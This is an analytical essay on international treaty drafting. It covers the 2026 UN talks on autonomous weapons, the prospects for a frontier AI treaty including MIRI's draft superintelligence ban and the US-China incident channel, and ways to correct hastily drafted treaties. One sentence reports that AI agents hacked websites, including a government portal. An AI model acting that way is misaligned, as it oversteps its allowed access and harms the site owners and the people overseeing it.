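The next day a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

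Support for a treaty was weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the resolution used the word "instrument" and a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines. The vote showed that hardly any government was prepared to oppose negotiations publicly, but the two most important opponents had now voted against them, three weeks before the conference.

### 16 to 21 November

On Monday 16 November Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part. Without consensus the conference could not adopt its agenda, so Thöni moved the talks into closed informal meetings. They stayed informal for most of the week. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* relays a Guardian report that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. On the last day, Egypt protested loudly that some states outside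 the convention could not take part, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The table follows his account, starting from Schialer's proposal.

| When | The experts' task | What they would produce |
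|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | [Negotiate] [consider and formulate] | A [protocol] [instrument or instruments] |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night, first version | Negotiate | A "protocol" |
| Friday night, second version | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
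| Friday night, third version | Negotiate | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | "An instrument" |

Schialer's draft called for a protocol, which is a treaty, so the experts could not have met their mandate with a set of guidelines. Each government could still have refused to join the protocol.

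A "framework protocol" would presumably still have been binding, but more general. Delegates did not know what it meant in practice, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. By Friday afternoon the draft also described the purpose mainly as specifying and codifying existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate". That moved the content towards the American position but kept the form of a treaty.

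Supporters of a treaty then accepted that the text might not be fully binding. France had been promoting a mix of binding and voluntary provisions. The "presumption of a protocol" would have required those who wanted something weaker to argue for it. Once the presumption was gone, the text still provided for some binding content but left open which parts would be binding and what legal form they would take.

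The 2 a.m. version dropped the promise of anything binding but kept "prohibitions and restrictions", so even a non-binding instrument would have had to list things that states should not do. By 3:30 this requirement had gone too, and the experts could in principle meet the mandate with a text that merely encouraged governments to share good practice.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters more politically than legally, because Russia could say that it had never agreed to negotiate. Legally, the noun after the verb matters much more than the verb. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. In 2021 the members of the weapons convention asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and those experts produced no treaty.

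In five years the mandate has moved from "possible measures" to "a set of elements of an instrument" and now to "an instrument". That is progress, though Løvold presents the result as a plain defeat. Anews reports that when the experts finish, they may recommend a legal form, including a binding protocol. A meeting of the parties in 2028 will then consider their conclusions. Opponents can therefore block the text in the expert group or block its adoption as a treaty at that meeting.

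The fight over procedure also kept the conference from carrying out its five-yearly review of how states apply the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

### How far the fullest account holds up

Other reports confirm the main points of Løvold's account. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gives the verb "elaborate" and the 2028 date. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) says that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours. Kommersant says the conference ended at about 5 a.m., which fits Løvold's times. But only Løvold gives the intermediate phrases and the times of 2:00 and 3:30, and no published UN record covers those hours.

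Accounts also differ on whether the final text refers to a legally binding instrument. Notizie.it says it does not, while Løvold mentions a "binding protocol", in quotation marks, as a possible later outcome. Anews supports him on this.

He writes that the United States and Russia together got what they had sought, which is harder to accept as it stands. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, in RBC-Ukraine's summary, said that Russia had stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Washington had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument and so could negotiate constructively and still benefit when Russia refused anything stronger.

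Other governments may have benefited as well. A Brazilian diplomat told reporters, "Some people are hiding behind Russia." Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States had resisted binding rules. The Guardian reported that France and Germany also preferred a non-binding document. Germany's foreign ministry said publicly that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support a different mandate.

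### Secrecy, the deadline and the veto

The public record from before November suggests that the consensus rule explains most of the result. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate. Both then voted against negotiations in New York. Their opposition can be explained without the events of the last night. As in the earlier example of a state with a veto, the text could move only as far as the most reluctant government allowed.

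Many of the governments at the Geneva talks had voted on the same subject in New York three weeks earlier, when a majority was enough to pass a call for negotiations. The Geneva talks required consensus and produced no such call. The comparison is rough, because a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding and is therefore easier to support.

Under a two-thirds rule, the parties to the convention would very probably have approved a mandate to negotiate. If the 70 that had publicly backed negotiations had all voted for the mandate, opponents would have needed 36 votes to block it. Press reports name about ten reluctant governments, and several of those might have accepted a mandate while hoping to weaken the treaty later.

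In December 2021 the parties met under the same rule, and Russia, the United States and others opposed a treaty mandate. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the expert group was only allowed to continue. This similar outcome makes it unlikely that one bad week or one unskilful chair caused the failure in 2026. But the 2021 conference also had a closing date, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the veto from that of the deadline.

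The approaching deadline helps explain why so much changed so late, because it made refusal by Russia and the United States more effective. Both had the same veto on Thursday 3 September, when the draft still contained the four disputed words and both praised its general direction. But the experts' mandate was about to expire, and without a report the group would have had nothing to send to the conference. In November, supporters of a treaty again gave way because they feared "leaving the conference empty-handed", as the Brazilian diplomat put it.

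More time might have saved some details. The United States said after the September session that the group had run out of time to agree on how to review modified weapons, though it prefers a slow process and so had a reason to say this. More time would probably not have led Russia to accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept it, but Schialer had published his proposal four weeks before the last day, which gave Moscow enough time to send new instructions if it had wanted to.

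The deadline also affected Russia and the United States, which both wanted the subject to stay within this convention, where they have a veto. If the conference had produced nothing, supporters of a treaty might have negotiated one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines. This risk may be why the Americans accepted two years instead of the five they had proposed, and why Russia accepted an "instrument" at all.

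The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. The text could be weakened without it, since the restriction to military objects had disappeared by July and the chair announced the deletion of another paragraph in front of everyone. Russia's basic position was already public, so cameras would have revealed nothing new about it. They might have mattered more for governments such as Britain and Japan, which had avoided a clear public refusal and could leave the objections to Russia.

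Closed meetings probably also made it easier for supporters of a treaty to back down, as Stasavage's argument about private concessions predicts. Austria and Brazil belonged to the group of seven that had proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027, and they would probably have been more embarrassed to drop the word "protocol" at midnight with campaigners in the room. In November, however, the majority made the largest concessions, and it might have left with no mandate if it had been more rigid.

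The consensus rule partly caused the secrecy in November, because one objection was enough to stop the agenda and move the talks into closed meetings. In September, Panama had suggested that the parties look at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. Using Article 8 would get around a refusal to start talks, but it might not remove the veto over the outcome. The article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980.

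## Whether a frontier AI treaty would be drafted the same way

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any of 128 parties could block the text, including many that will never build such a weapon. A treaty on frontier AI might begin in a much smaller room. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Only a few states are indispensable, because companies in very few countries build the leading models.
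2. The facts that negotiators need are military or commercial secrets.
3. AI improves so quickly that a slow negotiation would produce an outdated treaty.

If a frontier AI treaty were drafted the same way, a few people would write its text privately and quickly. All three premises for this conclusion are partly true, but they do not establish it.

### How many states would have to agree

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford University figures in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* (*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*).

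Two governments could therefore write a text, but they could not make strict limits last on their own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a rough guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also guess that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up.

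Other governments also control things that developers need. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. VOA reported that in November 2026 the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China claims the island and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, where Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement.

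How many governments must join depends on what the treaty does. A channel for reporting incidents needs only two. A ban on large training runs would need every country that has enough chips for such a run or makes essential parts of those chips, probably ten or so at first, which is still far fewer than at a UN conference. But a small group does not agree more easily if one member is content without a treaty, because even in talks between two states, either can block the agreement.

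### Secret facts and the companies that hold them

Negotiators would want to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and what unreleased models can do. Much of this is secret, but governments can protect it without hiding the treaty text. The START I treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, had a classified agreement covering the coordinates and diagrams of weapons sites. Governments could similarly publish the rules of an AI treaty and keep the list of data centres confidential.

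Officials may not have the facts either. According to Delo, no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to notifying regulators. The main US testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

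Drafters would therefore need help from the companies. Chemical manufacturers gave similar help with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They advised governments during the negotiations, met them at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and opened plants for trial inspections. The trials tested whether inspectors could do their work without learning trade secrets.

The conflict of interest would be worse with AI. Few chemical companies made chemical weapons, so the ban only required most of them to file paperwork and accept inspections. An AI treaty could restrict the main product of the companies advising on it. A developer that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its next model has a reason to recommend a threshold of 10²⁶. A rival that has already trained a larger model may prefer a lower threshold, which would stop others from catching up.

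Independent experts could notice this, but there are few of them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, and many of those presumably work for the developers. Even in closed talks, governments could put the same technical questions to several companies, keep a record of the answers, and leave the wording to people with no stake in it.

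### Whether fast progress creates a deadline

AI capabilities are growing fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. In 2025 METR, which tests AI models, found that the length of the software tasks the models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end of that period. At the seven-month rate, the length would grow more than 14-fold in 27 months, the time in which the Council of Europe's AI convention has received one ratification.

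AI systems have also started to cause incidents abroad. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

But fast AI progress does not set a fixed date the way US law did for the Uruguay Round. It happens a little every month, so a government can always postpone negotiations by another month.

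A government that expects its lead to grow may even gain by waiting. In the earlier example, A and B divided 100, would get 40 and 10 without a deal, and shared the surplus equally, so A got 65 and B got 35. Suppose A's progress in AI will raise its no-deal outcome to 50 within a year. The surplus will then be 40, and A will get 70 if it signs a year later. If there is also a probability *p* that a disaster during the year leaves both with nothing, waiting is worth 70 × (1 − *p*) to A, so A does better by signing now only if *p* is above about 7 percent. B would get 30 after a year instead of 35, so it prefers to sign now whatever the risk.

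So A has a reason to hurry only if it believes the danger is serious and near. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, as did Elon Musk. President Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes these reactions and reports that both governments later softened their tone. But neither has publicly treated the pace of progress as a reason to finish a treaty by a particular date.

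### What the United States and China have written down

The US–China talks are the nearest thing to a test of the argument. The presidents ended their Washington summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China published its own account the next day. A secretariat could combine the two accounts like this:

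> [The U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue] [The China-U.S. AI Dialogue] will hold its next exchange [by] [in] November 2026. The two countries will establish a communication channel for [SI] [AI] incidents.

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI". The difference hardly matters in a summary of talks, but it could in a treaty. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than humans, and by most accounts nobody has built one. Unless the treaty defined the term more broadly, a government could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" did not yet cover anything.

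The two governments agreed on the word "incident", but neither defined it, as Stan (2026) notes of the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials contacted each other directly instead, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

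Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations, but China gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

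The next day Bessent described the understanding on military AI, which appears in no written statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting it three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

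Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones that choose their own targets. The attack complies with the rule on launching because a human launched it. But the drones decide whom to hit, which breaks a rule that humans must take part in any military decision. Whether a machine has carried out a "major" action depends on whether the attack counts as one action or 500.

An unwritten understanding can still work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. Dobrynin later brought him a letter setting out the deal, but Kennedy returned it because he did not want a written record. The missiles were gone by April 1963. However, Kennedy had promised a single action that the Soviet Union could observe, whereas human control of military AI would have to last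 for years and would depend on software that the other side cannot inspect.

Each president can learn from a conversation what the other wants, and officials can start planning around it. But a conversation cannot settle which decisions the understanding covers, what a human must do to be "involved", or how to express either point in Chinese. Officials will have to negotiate these questions when they write the understanding down, and neither government will be able to prove that the other has already conceded one.

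Governments can put such understandings in writing. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding may be much broader, but its form is weaker.

Later reports have added little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a fourth Trump–Xi meeting was days away. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which differences within the American administration had slowed. The article's summary of the joint statement by Trump, Xi and President Putin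 of Russia lists subjects including nuclear risks and energy, but not AI.

So far the talks have been small and private, as the argument predicts. They have not quickly produced a text.

### An agreement written in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has already published a draft treaty, with a commentary by Scher and colleagues. They believe a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit the political will for this does not exist, and expect that governments would divide the subject among several agreements.

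Article I bans developing superintelligence. It also bans activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows how close developers can safely get. The next five articles contain most of the provisions for putting the treaty into practice. They measure groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Article | Main rule | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
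| II | Defines AI, superintelligence and 18 other terms | A narrower definition of AI; exact lists of chips and equipment |
| III | The United States and China run an executive council, and each has a veto | Which other states join the council |
| IV | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Final thresholds; how to monitor approved training |
| V | Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s go into declared facilities within 120 days | How to certify the destruction of chips |
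| VI | Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre | Which factories to cover, and how |

Later articles restrict research, allow inspections of suspected violations, protect whistleblowers and set out a process for disputes. If a state persists in violating the agreement, others may take "protective actions", which could include disabling its chips.

The thresholds in Articles IV and V complement each other. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore reach the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would be impractical.

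These limits are strict enough that the draft would stop ordinary work at the leading companies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also affect much smaller developers. A university in Brazil that trained a model for two weeks on 32 H100s would use almost 4 × 10²² operations. Unless an exemption applied, the university would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

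A government that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. This would make staying out worse, so, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the United States and China could write terms that other countries dislike and still expect most of them to join. This may be justified if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but other countries would be relying heavily on two governments to protect their interests.

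### Whether negotiators would use it in a crisis

The convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, drafted after Chernobyl, is a useful precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, government experts negotiated the text between 21 July and 15 August, and states adopted it on 26 September. It entered into force a month later. The experts could work this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention leaves the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, though more time would probably not have changed that.

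The guidelines were official, and notifying a neighbour is a small burden. Governments are less likely to use drafts written by outsiders. In 1997 lawyers, scientists and campaigners published a detailed model treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica circulated at the UN. When governments negotiated such a ban in 2017, they worked from a much shorter draft by the conference's president, a Costa Rican ambassador.

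MIRI's draft would therefore need a powerful government to sponsor it, and even then negotiators probably would not adopt all of it. They are more likely to copy the parts that take time to write, such as the definition of a group of chips or the procedure for moving chips between countries. Any numbers they copy could then become difficult to change, although Scher and colleagues describe many of them as guesses. The draft does let the head of its technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

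After a serious AI incident, officials might first turn to wording that both governments have already accepted, which is currently a few sentences about a dialogue and an incident channel. Scher and colleagues also propose a slower route to their agreement that starts with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel would fit into its early stages.

### A date without a draft

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed a deadline but no treaty text. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, with support from more than 200 prominent people, including employees of leading AI companies. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce these limits. It offered examples, such as a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of limits to governments.

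With four weeks left, no such agreement is publicly known. Fifteen months could have been enough, since governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months after Canada first invited them to. But the landmine campaign had a sponsoring government, a draft text from Austria and a way to go ahead without the main opponents. An AI agreement without the United States and China would not bind most frontier developers. Governments also lose nothing by missing the AI campaign's deadline. The closest result is the unwritten understanding on military AI, which has no enforcement.

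### Counting missiles and counting computation

Scher and colleagues take many of their precedents from arms control, where numerical limits are common. A 1922 treaty limited the size of warships and named the ones to be scrapped. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Under SALT I, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

These negotiators limited the weapons or explosions that worried them, whereas a limit on computation would restrict only a stand-in for what worries people about AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and get models of very different ability. Counting the operations also takes a special rule, because chips can perform them at different levels of precision.

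AI also changes much faster during a negotiation than the missile silos that START negotiators counted. START I took nine years of intermittent talks. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year, it would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time (3⁹ = 19,683). A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the talks began would need about 5 × 10²¹ when they ended, so MIRI's draft would not require its developer to report it. This trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for nine years, and the draft restricts research in order to stop it.

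### The Baruch Plan of 1946

An earlier nuclear negotiation fits the three premises better than START I does. At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, the technical facts were secret, and other countries were likely to catch up. American generals and scientists disagreed about whether catching up would take four or five years or as many as twenty.

The US government asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives of General Electric and Monsanto, so companies took part in the drafting. The consultants worked in private for about two months and proposed that an international authority own or control uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, so that no country could secretly turn a peaceful programme into a weapons programme.

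President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no state could veto. Under the plan he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs and discuss control afterwards.

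The American order of steps would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Waiting also improved the Soviet Union's position if there was no deal, since its first reactor started working on 25 December 1946.

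Baruch insisted on a vote before the end of the year, when three members were due to leave the UN's atomic energy commission. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the consent of the Soviet Union, which never agreed and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any system of inspections, so better drafting might not have saved the plan. A few people wrote the American text privately and fast, which is consistent with the argument for a small AI negotiation. But the Soviet Union had no part in writing it and did not accept it as the starting point.

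MIRI's draft gives China the same veto as the United States, which avoids one of the Baruch Plan's problems. But the problem of a shrinking lead remains, because the United States would have to give up its advantage, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and China would have to stop while it was behind.

### Speed, openness and refusal

Scher and colleagues want governments to have measures ready for "rapid adoption" and few states to have the power to change the agreement. They do not ask for secrecy, and they published their own draft for criticism. But negotiators of an AI treaty have a reason for privacy that landmine negotiators did not. If a leaked draft would ban large training runs from July, a developer has a reason to start one in June, and a government has time to hide chips. Negotiators could reduce the first risk by applying the ban to runs already in progress. Hidden chips are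 harder to deal with, so there is still a case for keeping some dates and inspection plans secret until they take effect.

Supporters of open drafting can reply that this justifies hiding a few details, not the whole text. Outside engineers might find a loophole in a definition within days, while a closed group might miss it. Openness would also let other countries object before the terms became hard to change. Campaigners who criticised the Council of Europe's closed drafting group made a similar point about the people its rules would affect. VOA paraphrased China's foreign ministry as also opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. However, the ministry was talking about the American supply-chain partnership, and China itself negotiates privately with the United States.

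The American government rejects the aim of a global treaty. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An opponent of a treaty could add that a rival might cheat, leaving the country that complied worse off. MIRI proposes inspections to address this, but they would require the United States to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

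The American position is not entirely consistent. Trump said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules or a narrow agreement on military use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". As long as that is true, private talks are more likely to produce further channels and oral understandings, which a president can announce without asking the Senate to approve a text.

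## Ways to correct a text drafted in haste

If governments wrote an AI treaty quickly and in private, they would make mistakes. A typist might drop a word, engineers might later find a loophole that the diplomats missed, or a number that looked sensible on the last night of negotiations might be useless two years later. These mistakes are much easier to fix before adoption, when a change needs only the delegations' agreement and no new ratifications.

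### Before the plenary adopts the text

Negotiators can agree at the start to publish the draft at fixed points, such as after every round, so that outsiders can catch loopholes and harmful terms while there is still time to fix them. Setting the dates in advance matters because a chair who is free to choose when to publish will tend to wait until objections can no longer change much. Governments can still evade the rule by moving disputed clauses into a separate, unpublished paper.

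A minimum period for objections gives delegations time to catch errors and unexpected changes in the final text. On the last morning of the biological weapons review conference in December 2001, the chair of the drafting committee released a draft final declaration. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002), which reprints it, notes missing words and inconsistent spelling. The conference broke down that day for other reasons, but delegations would have had only hours to check the text. A rule could require 48 hours between the release of a final text and its adoption. Opponents might use those hours to reopen the compromise, and negotiators might just rush to finish before the 48 hours begin. Chairs can also usually waive such rules. The UN General Assembly normally requires proposals to circulate the day before a vote, but its president can make an exception for amendments,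 which are often the late changes that most need checking.

In a legal review, lawyers check definitions, cross-references and translations, but the review can also become a second negotiation. Canada and the EU announced the end of their trade talks in September 2014 and completed the legal review in February 2016. By then they had replaced the agreement's system for settling investors' claims with a permanent tribunal. This was a change of policy, though many critics of the old system welcomed it. Publishing a comparison of the texts before and after the review would at least show everyone what the lawyers had changed.

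Technical reviewers should look for ways around the text. In the invented clause, a developer must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An engineer would soon notice that a company could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, stop, and start a "new" run of the same size on the result. The finished model would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither run would need reporting. Applying the threshold to all the computation that went into a model would close this gap.

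If the draft must stay secret, governments can give outside experts security clearance to review it. The experts may have clients or employers who benefit from a loophole, as many of the advisers on the Trans-Pacific Partnership had an interest in its terms. A government can also claim independent review while a secrecy agreement prevents the reviewers from revealing that it ignored their advice. Publishing the reviewers' names, their employers and a short unclassified opinion would make both problems harder to hide.

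### After adoption

Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers cases where the states concerned agree that a treaty's text contains an error. The depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original treaty, circulates a proposed correction and sets a time limit for objections. If nobody objects, it corrects the text. The corrected version replaces the faulty one from the beginning, unless the states decide otherwise (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980).

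Delegates adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court on the last night of a conference in Rome in July 1998. The UN then issued corrections on six dates between November 1998 and January 2002. This procedure can fix wrong cross-references and mismatched translations, but not a decision that governments meant to make and later regret, such as a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governments may be tempted to present a late concession as a typing mistake, which is why the change from "shall" to "should" in the Paris Agreement aroused suspicion. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any signatory can object to a proposed correction.

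Legislators who review a treaty catch terms that their country will not accept, though usually too late to rewrite them. They can also change its terms for their own country alone. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions, one of which barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. If every member did the same, a government suspected of cheating could insist that only laboratories on its own territory test the evidence.

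Review conferences can deal with faults that appear only once a treaty is in use, but members often bring other quarrels to them. McLeish notes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that the Fourth Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted no final report. The members were divided over investigations of chemical attacks in Syria. Between March and July 2019, two ambassadors held six rounds of consultations to find points on which the members could still agree. By October, the ambassadors wanted others to take over the job.

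An expiry date forces governments to decide again. One might have ended the 1947 trade agreement's exception for older laws much sooner. But a government that prefers no limits only has to wait for the term to expire. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so the extension agreed in 2021 ran out in February 2026. The rule that replaces an expired term therefore matters as much as the date. If an AI training limit of 10²⁴ operations expires and no limit replaces it, the state with the most chips can hold out for better terms, whereas if a limit of 10²³ replaces it, that state has to win enough votes for a new one.

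Amendment can fix anything in principle, but it is usually slow. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the parties (65 of 193) must support holding an amendment conference. At the conference, a majority of all parties (at least 97) must vote for the change, and none may vote against it. The amendment binds every party once all the governments that voted for it have ratified it. Wider support therefore makes ratification harder, because a change that 190 governments vote for needs 190 ratifications.

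### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its drafters knew the science was changing, so they let the parties adjust the limits without amending the treaty. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

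At first, that two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few big users could together block a change. An amending text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) replaced this condition with two separate majorities, one of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and one of the remaining parties, mostly industrialised countries.

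Suppose 100 of these developing countries and 50 other parties vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes overall, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. Even if all 100 developing countries voted for it, it would fail without 26 votes from the others. Once adopted, the adjustment binds even the parties that voted against it, normally six months after the depositary circulates it, according to the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

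In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the limit on HCFCs, which were replacing more damaging chemicals called CFCs. Each industrialised country's limit had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus an allowance equal to 3.1 percent of its CFC consumption that year. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight". A country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, weighted by the harm they do, lost 300 tonnes of its allowance. No parliament had to ratify the change, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, as the date it took effect for all parties.

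The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust only the limits on chemicals it already covers. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They used both procedures at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen. The adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment, which added HCFCs, took effect in June 1994.

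The parties seem to have adopted all their adjustments by consensus. The voting rule probably still helps, since a reluctant government knows that the others can outvote it. A majority could abuse this power by imposing burdens that fall mainly on a few countries, which would then have to comply or leave.

### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its annexes list particular chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check. All changes to these lists go through an easier procedure than amendment. So do changes to most other annex provisions, if they are purely administrative or technical.

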